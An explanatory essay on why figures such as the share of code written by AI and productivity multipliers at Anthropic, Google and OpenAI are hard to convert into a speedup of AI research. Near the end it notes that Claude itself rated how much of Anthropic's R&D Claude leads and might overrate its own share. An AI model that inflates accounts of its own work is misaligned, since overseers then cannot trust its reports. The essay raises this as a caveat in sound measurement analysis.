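# Why the share of work done by AI and productivity multipliers are hard to convert into a research speedup

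## What do these measures say, and what do forecasters want to know?

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. Merged code is code that a team has accepted into a shared body of software, so it doesn't include a script that somebody runs once and deletes. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, the tool through which Claude edits and runs software by itself. How much did this increase speed up the company's research?

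The research here is AI research and development (AI R&D), the work of making AI models better. Anthropic divides it into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing the training of models) and research in the narrower sense (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). Code is only one of several inputs. Both kinds of work also use compute (processing power, in practice large numbers of specialised chips), which is needed to train new models and to run the smaller experiments that test whether ideas work.

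Other figures for the same company in the same year suggest very different amounts of change. The prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing puts Claude's share of code contributions in September at over 90%, and the code per engineer over the three months to the end of September at more than 45 times the 2024 average, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). Yet the company also said that month, as Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported, that Claude "leads" about a quarter of its AI R&D. Then there are the results of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data in the autumn. Staff who used the strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, and METR concluded that Anthropic's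 models were improving roughly twice as fast as a year earlier; both numbers are in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

These figures can all be right. They answer different questions, and only METR's "twice as fast" is close to the one that forecasters ask.

Forecasters want to know how much AI speeds up research because AI models help build their successors. A model that takes over much of the coding and experiments makes the next model arrive sooner, and the next model takes over more. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each round leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it helps build its successor. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is this loop once AI systems can run it without people.) According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, the first systems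 able to fully automate AI development could perhaps create dramatically more advanced ones within months, even on a fixed stock of chips, although scarce compute for experiments and months-long training runs would slow them down. Any forecast of when AI development will be fully automated has to start from an estimate of how much AI already speeds it up.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has estimated how much his own forecast depends on this. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its staff saw a 4x "productivity uplift" from the model Mythos Preview. Greenblatt replied in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that he thought this very unlikely if it meant that the AI was worth as much as having every employee work four times faster. If he believed it, his median estimate for the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an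 AI able to take over the coding at an AI company, would drop from four years away to about 1.3. His median for AI matching the human staff at AI R&D as a whole would drop from five years to about 2.5. Nearly all of that shift would come from learning that current models are closer to those milestones than he had thought, rather than from expecting faster progress afterwards.

Anthropic has also tied some of its safety commitments to the speed of research. Its policy sets a threshold at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of improvement in AI capabilities. By that point, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be closely monitoring its own AI development. In August 2026 Anthropic judged that its models had not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models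 of mid-July had already crossed it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, and that it based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A company could fall short of such a threshold even if AI wrote all the code it merged, or cross it with a much lower share.

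### Four things that "uplift" can mean

Much of Greenblatt's complaint about the 4x was that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what it was a multiple of. He separates four possible meanings, which this section illustrates with invented numbers for a restaurant chef who has bought a food processor.

Greenblatt cares most about *serial labour acceleration*. This is the number X at which a company would be indifferent between keeping AI and giving it up to have all its staff do everything X times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Suppose the chef would give up her food processor to do everything 1.5 times as fast, from chopping to tasting to ordering the fish, but not for any smaller speedup. Her serial labour acceleration from the food processor is then 1.5x.

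*Parallel labour acceleration* uses the same test, but with more people instead of faster people. The company gives up AI and receives X times as many staff, with the same mix of skills and the same knowledge of the company as its current staff. The chef might give up the machine only in exchange for a second cook who is as good as she is and knows the menu as well, which makes her parallel figure 2x. This is higher than her serial figure because a second cook would help her less than being twice as fast. Some steps have to be done in order, however many people are present. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of a robot factory, where no number of extra engineers could double productivity in ten minutes because someone must first find, build and test each improvement.

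*Current work acceleration* is how many times longer the company would take to repeat the work it actually did last week if it had no AI. For the chef it might be 3x, because last week's menu was full of shredded cabbage and finely sliced fennel. She chose those dishes because she owned the machine, and would have cooked something else if she'd had only a knife.

The last notion is the *fraction of work done by AIs*, and the share of merged code is one example. A food processor may cut 90% of the chef's vegetables by weight, but she still decides what to cut and how finely, loads the machine, checks the result and sometimes throws it away. Similarly, Greenblatt calls this notion a bit confusing because people may spend a lot of time gaining enough context to tell the AI what to do, and it is unclear how to count that time.

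Different measures of the same kitchen machine gave 1.5x, 2x, 3x and 90%, and all four figures are correct. Greenblatt thinks the gaps between measures are large in AI companies too. He considers a parallel acceleration much less useful than a serial one of the same size. He also says that AIs doing 90% of the work can be far less useful than a tenfold serial acceleration, depending on how one defines the work. His guess for Anthropic in April 2026 was a serial labour acceleration of about 1.55x, or about 1.75x on research engineering alone. He had low confidence in this guess, which predates the internal models that Anthropic finished training between July and October.

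### From a share of work to faster AI progress

Getting from "Claude wrote 80% of the merged code" to "AI is improving X times faster" takes three conversions, each of which requires information that the number being converted doesn't contain. The first converts the share of work into a labour speedup. The second converts the labour speedup into an AI R&D speedup, which is the factor by which research on algorithms and methods goes faster. The third converts the AI R&D speedup into an AI progress speedup, which is the factor by which the models themselves improve faster.

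Converting a share into a labour speedup requires the most additional information. Forecasters need to know how long people would have taken to do the AI's part of the work, and how long they now spend providing context, writing instructions and checking the output. They also need to know how much of the job falls outside the measured part, since a share of code doesn't measure time spent planning experiments or arguing over results. Some of the output may also be work that nobody would have bothered to do before.

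An estimate by Kwa (2026) shows how much depends on such facts. Kwa is a METR researcher giving his own view, and some of his colleagues disagree with it. He starts from a different Anthropic figure than the 80% share, which is that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI coding tools took hold. He then assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps them with nothing else, and that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. Under a standard economic production function, these assumptions make researchers about 2.8 times (the square root of 8) as productive.

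Kwa then loosens the assumptions. If AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also needs 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, it falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. The 1.83 figure comes from ten developers in an experiment with early-2025 AI tools, and Kwa calls it sketchy. His central estimate for the help from coding tools is around 2.5x, and he would expect more if AI also speeds up the rest of the job.

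The next step is to convert the labour speedup into an AI R&D speedup, which requires knowing how much research depends on compute as well as on people. A team that thinks of experiments four times as fast, with no more chips than before, will soon have a backlog of experiments to run. Greenblatt guesses that a fourfold serial labour acceleration would make AI R&D go about 2.15 times as fast if compute for experiments stayed the same.

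Converting a speedup in AI R&D into a speedup in AI progress requires knowing how much of the improvement in models comes from better methods and how much from larger training runs. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds to methods. Faster research speeds up only that part, so his 2.15x speedup in AI R&D becomes about 1.75x in AI progress. On these guesses, if a company's staff in effect became four times as fast, its models would improve less than twice as fast. The guesses are rough, and Redwood Research says that quite different weights for labour and compute are also somewhat plausible.

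METR instead measured the AI progress speedup directly, using the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones. It estimated that since October 2025 the scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This method doesn't need the share of code written by AI, but it doesn't identify the cause of the speedup. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and its best guess, as Rodriguez reports it, is that about 80% of the present speedup comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI. Outsiders can hardly check that judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The 1.9 estimate also covers only one company and only tasks with a clear specification.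 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but still wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research, as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

For most companies and most months nobody outside has that kind of access, and a published share may be all there is. It is then tempting to skip the three conversions and use a shortcut:

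speedup = 1 / (1 − share)

If a project used to take people 100 hours and AI now does 80% of it, people have 20 hours of work left. Dividing 100 by 20 gives 5, so by this reasoning an 80% share means a 5x speedup and a 90% share means 10x. The implied speedup rises steeply as the share nears 100%, reaching 20x at 95% and 100x at 99%.

This formula gives Anthropic's staff a multiplier of 5x in May 2026 and 10x in September. That comparison holds only if the two code shares count the same thing, which is uncertain because Infobae found no definition of a "contribution" in the prospectus. For the 26% of AI R&D that Claude "leads", the formula gives 1.35x. The formula depends on several assumptions, the first of which is about what the company counted.

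## What is counted when a company says AI wrote most of its code?

A code share is the amount of code a company credits to AI divided by all the code it chooses to count. In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic's chief executive put Claude's share of the company's code at 90%, while Greenblatt put it at about 50%. Much of the gap came from what each was counting.

### The dispute over 90%

The argument started in March 2025, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the world was three to six months away from a point where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months AI might be writing essentially all of it. It is unclear from the transcript, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), whose code he meant. He added that programmers would still have to specify what a program is for, make the overall design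 decisions and judge whether a design is secure. So he expected people to keep doing an important part of the programming after AI was writing 90% of the code.

In September 2025 Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In a later interview with Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, he said that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff restated this as 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly". Several news articles reported the first answer without this qualification.

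In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published that October, Greenblatt disputed the claim. He believed that AI wrote about 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams, and that the average for the whole company was more like 50%. Both figures would hold if, for example, those teams produced a third of the merged lines and AI wrote 30% of everyone else's. He also thought that the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if one counted all code that was at all useful, including scripts run only once. He relied on Amodei's public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic staff, so the 50% is an outsider's estimate, and nobody has published a count to check it against.

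To judge Amodei's prediction, Greenblatt counted the kind of code that employees sometimes write or might otherwise have written, and mostly counted it when it was added to the shared codebase. He left out code that a model produces during its training, synthetic data (material that AI generates for other models to learn from), and training environments (simulated tasks on which a model practises) that AI generates in bulk. He did count AI's work on an environment that an employee might plausibly have built. He also counted code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, as long as it was the sort of thing that people do write, which favoured Amodei.

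On the narrower count of merged lines, AI's share seems to have reached 90% later than the three to six months Amodei predicted. Anthropic's figure for May 2026, fourteen months after the prediction, was "more than 80%". Its figure of over 90% is for September 2026, eighteen months after the prediction, and may not be a share of merged lines. Greenblatt's guess of nine to fifteen months was closer than Amodei's but possibly still too early.

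### One week of code, three shares

The share of code written by AI can depend heavily on which code is counted. Suppose that in one week a research team merges 2,000 lines of code, half of them written by AI. The team also runs 6,000 lines of one-off scripts to plot results and check data, and AI wrote 5,800 of those lines. In the same week, an automated process uses AI to generate 92,000 lines of practice tasks for the next model. AI's share is 50% if only merged code is counted, 85% if the scripts are included, and 98.8% if the practice tasks are included as well.

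| What the team counts | All lines | AI's lines | AI's share | 1 / (1 − share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 2x |
| Merged code and one-off scripts | 8,000 | 6,800 | 85% | 6.7x |
| Merged code, scripts and generated tasks | 100,000 | 98,800 | 98.8% | 83x |

The last column uses the shortcut formula to convert each share into a speedup. The results range from 2x to 83x for the same people in the same week, during which they typed 1,200 lines.

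The first row counts only merged lines, so it misses some useful research code. A script that shows an idea doesn't work, for example, can be worth more than a good deal of merged code. Greenblatt would ideally have included some of this unmerged code, but he thought it would be hard to measure. The third row is a much weaker measure of how much human work AI has taken over, because employees would never have written 92,000 lines of practice tasks by hand.

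News readers can easily miss which denominator a company used. Anthropic's June 2026 essay gave both the 80% figure for merged code and a leadership estimate of 90% or more, which included scripts and experimental code. In covering the essay, The Decoder put over 90% in its headline, while The Next Web used the headline *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

### Lines, commits and pull requests

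Companies most often count lines of code, but they can also count characters, commits or pull requests. A commit is a set of changes that a programmer saves together. A pull request is a proposal to add one or more commits to the shared codebase, which colleagues can review before accepting.

Suppose AI's 1,000 merged lines in the example came in 10 large pull requests, and people's 1,000 lines came in 30 small ones. AI's share would then be 50% by line but 25% by pull request. If AI's pull requests were the smaller ones, its share would be higher by pull request than by line. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors at Anthropic. If each was its own pull request, counting pull requests would give each fix as much weight as a new feature that took weeks to build. Counting characters gives a long comment more weight than a short line that was difficult to get right.

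The largest published count by pull request comes from GitHub, the biggest site for hosting code. AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, opened over 40% of all pull requests there in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. That figure includes pull requests that were never accepted, and it covers hobby projects as well as commercial software. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard found a lower share when they studied only companies. Agents were responsible for 10.8% of the pull requests in their data, which covered 300 million work events at more than 700 software companies between 2021 and March 2026, as UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports.

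Chen and Stratton also compared several units of output at the same companies. After a company introduced coding agents, its lines of code rose by 30% on average, its pull requests by 23% and its commits by 20%. The rate at which teams closed the tasks and larger features on their to-do lists showed no statistically significant change. The tasks hadn't become larger or more complex either, so that doesn't explain why teams weren't closing more of them. A company with average results could therefore truthfully report a 30% gain in output or no detectable gain, depending on which unit it counted.

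Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* puts the share of code its teams write with Claude Code's assistance at 70–90%. As use of the tool spread through the company, the number of pull requests each engineer merged per day rose by 67%. The shortcut formula converts that share of code into a speedup of 3.3x to 10x, whereas the daily count per engineer grew only 1.67x. Anthropic calls pull requests an incomplete measure of speed, and they could understate the change if each one now contains more work than before. It also considers them a close proxy for shipping features, which is what engineering teams care about.

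### Who gets credit for a line

People and AI often work on the same line. Suppose an engineer on the invented team rewrites 300 of AI's 1,000 lines before merging them. AI's share is 50% if the company credits each line to whoever wrote it first, and 35% if it credits whoever edited it last. If the company counts all code written with AI's assistance, the share could be 100%, because the engineers may have asked AI for help with every line they typed themselves.

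Companies' wording hints at which rule they follow, but usually not clearly enough to identify it. The Russian technology company Yandex says that 90% of its new lines of code in November 2026 were created with the help of AI, according to Sostav's *96% инженеров «Яндекса» используют ИИ при написании кода*. In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) compares that 42% with Google's much higher figure and warns that the two measure different work. Sonar's respondents were also estimating the share in their own code, whereas Google was describing the code of one company that builds AI models.

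Google has published the longest series of these figures. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code (Fortune, 2024). The share was around 30% in 2025 and reached 50% that autumn, according to *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026). It was 75% in April 2026, Pichai (2026) announced in *Cloud Next '26*. EconoTimes was still using that number in late October.

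The formula would turn this series into speedups of 1.3x, 1.4x, 2x and 4x. That would mean Google's engineers became three times as fast in eighteen months, but Pichai's April announcement contains no figure for engineering speed across the company. The closest figure is for a single code migration, which means moving software from one system or language to another. Agents and engineers together finished it six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier. Pichai called the migration particularly complex, but it is one project that he picked for an announcement to Google's customers, so its speedup can't be taken as the average.

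Pichai described the 75% as "AI-generated and approved by engineers". That description leaves out how many lines the engineers changed before approving the code and how long they spent on it.

### Anthropic's 80%, 8x and 45x

Anthropic explains its 80% in more detail than Google does its 75%. The figure is the share of lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude, and a footnote gives two reasons why it may be too low. The system that traces lines to Claude misses some, and the remaining lines include files that other software generated automatically. Suppose Anthropic traces 82 of every 100 merged lines to Claude, and ordinary software generated 6 of the other 18. People then wrote at most 12, so Claude's share of the lines written by Claude or people is at least 82 out of 94, or 87%. The footnote doesn't cover lines that Claude wrote and an engineer later changed.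 If Anthropic credits all of those to Claude, that would raise the figure.

Anthropic also measured how much code each engineer merges per day. This stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it for an engineer to copy and paste. It rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer, and by the second quarter it was 8 times the 2024 level. The essay's opening compares the same 8x with 2021–2025, which can't be quite right if output was already rising in 2025. Anthropic calls the 8x "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity over quality. It says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they produce, so they have little reason to pad their code. But AI could still write longer code than a person would, even if nobody wanted it to.

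Together, the 80% and the 8x imply that most of Claude's lines at Anthropic are additions to what engineers used to produce. For example, an engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024, when Claude wrote almost none of them, would now merge 800, with Claude writing at least 640. Claude can have taken over at most 100 lines a day from her, so at least 540 of its lines are extra. The shortcut formula assumes that the amount of work stays fixed while AI takes over a growing part of it, but the amount of code each engineer merges has grown eightfold.

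The same arithmetic makes the figures in the prospectus look odd. At 45 times her 2024 output, the engineer from the last paragraph would merge 4,500 lines a day. If Claude's share were exactly 90%, 450 of those lines would not be Claude's, which is more than four times what she wrote by hand in 2024. Yet Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports from the amended filing that Anthropic's engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing AI's work. Claude's share may really be about 98%, which would leave her 90 lines a day. Or much of the remainder may be code that other software generated, or that Claude wrote and Anthropic couldn't trace.

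The prospectus doesn't define "contributions", and they may not be lines of code. Infobae notes that the prospectus also leaves unclear how much of Claude's code goes into use without human edits. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. It also has a commercial interest in the number, since it sells the coding tool that it credits with the work.

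Code volume now looks like a poor guide to productivity. It went from 8 times to more than 45 times the 2024 level in one quarter, if Anthropic counted it the same way both times. Even the staff's own ratings of their productivity, which are probably too high, rose less over a longer period, from about 4x in March to about 12x in the autumn, among those using the strongest internal model.

### Why 90% might mean less than 2x

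Along with the dispute over the share, Redwood Research published Greenblatt's guess that even if Claude did write 90% of Anthropic's code, the boost to engineers' productivity would be much less than 10x, and probably less than 2x. His main reason was that AI makes low-value code very easy to produce, so people ask for a lot of it, which raises AI's share but adds only slightly to what the engineers achieve. He also suspected that staff at an AI company might use AI for tasks it isn't good for, to learn how to get the most out of it or to test their own product.

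One of his readers objected that this couldn't be true of merged code. The reader argued that developers at a good company may use AI to write code but remain responsible for the quality of everything they submit. If AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's merged code and the boost was still below 2x, the quality of that code must have dropped a lot. The reader would have been surprised by a boost under 4x.

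Suppose a team used to merge 1,000 lines of code a week. With AI, it still does that work, but people write 500 of the lines and AI writes the other 500. AI also writes 4,000 lines of tests, dashboards and cleanup that the team would have skipped before. AI's share is now 4,500 of 5,000 lines, or 90%. If each extra line is worth as much as an old one, the team's output has risen to 5x what it was. It has risen to the reader's 4x if each extra line is worth 75% as much as an old one, and to Greenblatt's 2x if each is worth 25% as much.

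Code review doesn't settle which of these is closer. Reviewers check that code works and that colleagues will be able to maintain it, so all 4,000 extra lines could pass even if they were for a dashboard that nobody much needed. Still, the extra code is unlikely to be worthless, since a team that has to review everything it merges has some reason to turn down code it has no use for. At Anthropic, Claude made 800 fixes that reduced a class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic had not thought the job worth four years of someone's time, so its value was presumably lower than that, though still well above zero.

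The best evidence on the value of extra code comes from the companies Chen and Stratton studied, where 30% more lines brought no measurable increase in finished tasks. This supports Greenblatt's figure only weakly, because agents did far less of the work at those companies than at Anthropic and the data end in March 2026. His figure is also a guess, made before the models that now write most of Anthropic's code existed. The example overstates AI's benefit in one respect, because it ignores the hours people spend telling AI what to write and reading the 4,500 lines it returns.

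## Whose work is it when people spend their time on context, instructions and checking?

An engineer who hands a task to an AI agent still has to explain what she wants and judge what comes back. She may first need to read old code, experiment logs or a colleague's notes to understand the problem. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, found this context-gathering time hard to count. He doesn't propose a rule for counting it, and the choice of rule makes a large difference even for a single task.

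### A ten-hour task

Suppose an engineer has to add a feature to software that another team wrote. Without AI, this takes her 10 hours: 4 to understand the code, 1 to design the change, 4 to write it and 1 to test it. With an AI agent, she spends 3 hours gaining context, half an hour writing instructions (which include her design) and 1 hour checking the result. The agent writes and tests the code in 1 hour. Her own time falls from 10 hours to 4.5.

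| What counts as the work | Calculation | AI's share | 1 / (1 − share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | all of them | 100% | no finite value |
| Baseline hours saved | (10 − 4.5) / 10 | 55% | 2.2x |
| Steps taken over | writing and testing, 2 of 4 | 50% | 2x |
| Hours now spent | 1 / (4.5 + 1) | 18% | 1.2x |

The engineer's actual speedup, measured in her own time, is 10 divided by 4.5, or 2.2x. Only the share of baseline hours saved yields that figure.

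The count of steps credits AI with the 5 hours of writing and testing, which is close to the 5.5 hours the engineer saves only because two omissions nearly cancel. It leaves out the 1.5 hours she saves on understanding and design, and the extra hour she spends on checking. The share of hours now spent gives a faster agent less credit. If the agent finished in six minutes, its share would drop from 18% to 2%, although the engineer would still save 5.5 hours.

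The share of baseline hours saved is the speedup in another form. If a task takes H hours by hand and h hours of a person's time with AI, the share saved is 1 − h/H, which the shortcut formula turns into H/h, the speedup. A company needs H and h to calculate the share, and once it has them it can calculate the speedup directly. The 55% therefore can't serve as evidence for the 2.2x.

H is also the number a company is least likely to have. Its records might show that the engineer spent 4.5 hours and that the agent wrote every line. If the work would have taken her 10 hours by hand, AI made her 2.2 times as fast. At 6 hours, the speedup is only 1.3x, and at 4 hours, the agent slowed her down. Somebody has to estimate H or time people on similar tasks without AI, as METR did in its trials with software developers.

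### Does reading the code count?

Some engineers would say that the hours spent reading code aren't part of the task. Without those hours, the job takes 6 hours by hand and 1.5 hours with the agent, so AI saves 75% of the work and the speedup is 4x, instead of 55% and 2.2x. An engineer who says that AI makes her four times as fast "at coding" may mean this, and she would be right about that part of the job, but each feature still takes 4.5 hours in total.

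The best argument for leaving context out is that people can reuse it. Suppose the engineer adds five features to the same software and has to understand the code only once. By hand, she needs 34 hours: 4 for reading and 30 for the rest. With the agent, she needs 10.5 hours: 3 for reading and 7.5 for the rest. Her speedup is now 3.2x, and each further feature brings it closer to 4x.

This assumes that she understands the code equally well either way. People learn a lot about a program by writing it, and an engineer who only checks an agent's work may have to reread much of the code before the next feature. If she needs the 3 hours of context every time, the five features take her 22.5 hours and the speedup is 1.5x. Her knowledge may also go out of date sooner at a company like Anthropic, where each engineer merged eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

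Agents can also shorten the reading. If the agent's explanation of the other team's code cut the engineer's context time from 3 hours to 1, her total time would fall to 2.5 hours and her speedup would rise to 4x, with AI's share of the lines still at 100%. There are signs of this at OpenAI. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and as far as the company knows they haven't moved to another channel staffed by people. Several teams that held office hours to help with experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Agents seem to be answering some of the questions that researchers used to bring to colleagues, and a share of merged code doesn't count that help.

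### What agent users do with their time

How much context matters depends on how people divide their time. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, which predates today's agents, describes software engineering as a large part of AI research, but software engineering includes reading and debugging code as well as writing it. Kwa's estimate assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding. Converting it into a research speedup depends on how much of that half was typing and how much was working out what to type.

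AI companies' data on agent users mostly count decisions, tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) and sessions instead of hours. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. This fits the invented engineer, who keeps the design and hands over the writing. But this split in decisions doesn't show how she divides her hours, because a single planning decision can take a day of thought, while an agent makes hundreds of small choices in a minute.

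The same analysis found that Claude does more work per instruction when the person knows more about the subject. One explanation is that time spent on context is recovered later, because someone who understands the problem can describe a larger piece of it at once and has less to correct afterwards. Experts may also bring different tasks, so the comparison can't show that an extra hour of reading would have the same effect. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that a company could raise its speedup just by having people skip the reading.

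OpenAI sorted the tokens from its research staff's coding agents by type of activity. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August every type had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. That suggests people do most of the planning themselves, although tokens probably understate any planning that agents do, because a plan for a week of work may fit in a paragraph while the code for it runs to thousands of lines.

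Checking has become a larger concern as agents write more. The Next Web, citing Anthropic's June essay, reported that human code review is now the constraint inside the company. Suppose the agent in the ten-hour task returned three times as much code for the same feature, and the engineer needed 3 hours to check it instead of 1. Her time would rise to 6.5 hours and her speedup would fall to 1.5x, while a company that counts lines of code would record three times the output.

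### Waiting, and running several agents at once

The 2.2x speedup holds only if the engineer does something useful during the hour the agent runs. If she watches the screen instead, each feature takes 5.5 hours of her time and the speedup is 1.8x. In a 45-hour week she would finish 4.5 features by hand, about 8 if she waits for the agent each time, and 10 if she always works on the next feature while it runs.

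Running several agents at once lets her work on other features during the waits, but she still can't finish more than 10 a week, a 2.2x speedup, because each one needs 4.5 hours of her attention. To go faster, she would have to spend less time on each feature. She may not reach 10, because she has to remember where she was each time she switches features. If that takes half an hour per wait, each feature takes 5 hours of her time and the speedup is 2x.

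AI companies run far more agents than this example needs. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, reported that in August 2026 the busiest of Anthropic's internal platforms had about 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at any given moment. OpenAI compared agents' running time with people's working time across its research organisation. Before June 2026, agents ran for less time in total than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, counting 8 hours as a workday.

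That ratio would put AI's share of all hours at 76% (3.1 out of 4.1), and the shortcut formula would turn that share into 4.1x. Here the formula just adds the agents' hours to the people's and divides by the people's, which treats an hour of an agent's running time as equal to an hour of a researcher's work. The engineer who finishes 10 features in 45 hours uses 10 hours of agent time, so AI's share is 18%. If she had her agents try many versions of each feature and test them all, they might run for 140 hours a week. AI's share would then match OpenAI's 76%, but she would still finish 10 features. The features might be better, but the hours don't measure how much better.

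OpenAI also reports that a growing number of researchers run four or more agents at the same time. Its count takes each day's peak and includes subagents, which are agents started by another agent to do part of a job, so a researcher could reach four by giving one instruction to one agent. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's agent use would cost more than $600 a day, and use at the 90th percentile would cost more than $7,000. The heavier user probably didn't save more than ten times as many hours, because there are too few hours in a working day.

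Some of the growth in agent time probably helped researchers get more done. OpenAI says that researchers contribute code faster, and that in August 2026 the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. But the company's compute also grew over that time, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

### Rating the person's role

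A company can rate what role the person still plays in each task, instead of dividing the work between people and AI. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) proposed a scale for this. O\*NET, a database that economists use to study automation, describes about 1,000 occupations in the US economy by the tasks they involve, but its tasks are too broad to track AI research. Epoch AI therefore made its own list of more than sixty tasks at AI companies, in six categories from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. It rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

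| Level | What AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing | Everything |
| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Works much as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | Large chunks of the task | Directs closely, makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4, leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course and approves the output |
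| 5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

This scale has an advantage over a share of code because it covers work that produces no code, such as choosing an experiment or watching a training run for problems. Epoch AI also tried to split tasks whose parts AI might automate at very different times, so that one rating wouldn't cover both an easy part and a hard part. It calls the ratings quite subjective and warns that the list could miss new tasks and include some that AI systems won't need, such as writing a memo to summarise results for colleagues.

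Raters could reasonably disagree about the ten-hour task. The agent wrote and tested the whole feature after half an hour of instructions, and the engineer then checked and approved it, which sounds like level 4. But she also spent 3 hours reading and made the design herself, which could justify level 3. Whether AI "led" depends on whether her reading and design count as part of the task, which is Greenblatt's problem again.

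### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic applied the scale to its own research in September 2026, labelling the levels AL0 to AL5. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the resulting index, along with figures on how the company oversees its agents and divides its compute. The 26% of AI R&D that Claude "leads" comes from this index.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, explains how Anthropic measured Claude's share of its AI research and development. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth, including 378 of the most specific kind. Claude then investigated how staff carry out these tasks and how much AI takes part, and a separate Claude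 model assigned the levels of AI involvement.

By August, Claude was at AL4 for 26% of the measured work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so more than 64% was at AL3. None was at AL5, which Mint describes as requiring AI to find a problem, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, all without a person.

The meaning of "26% of the work" depends on how each task is weighted. Suppose Claude leads 26 tasks out of 100. If those 26 would each take a person 2 hours and the other 74 would each take 10 hours, Claude leads 7% of the work by hours. If the 26 would each take 20 hours and the others 5 hours, it leads 58%. The sample also comes from a month when staff already had strong agents, so it contains the tasks they chose to do with AI available.

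Another difficulty is that Claude rated how much of the work Claude led. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk in using AI to evaluate AI's work, as well as the lack of a standard method across companies. Claude might overrate its own share, but the records could also mislead an unbiased judge. Instructions to an agent and the agent's output are recorded, while an engineer who reads code for three hours may leave no record. A judge working from documents would then see a short request followed by a finished feature. If this happens often, the index overstates how much Claude leads. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators working inside the company monitor metrics like this one, and they could check a sample of the ratings by asking the people who did the tasks.

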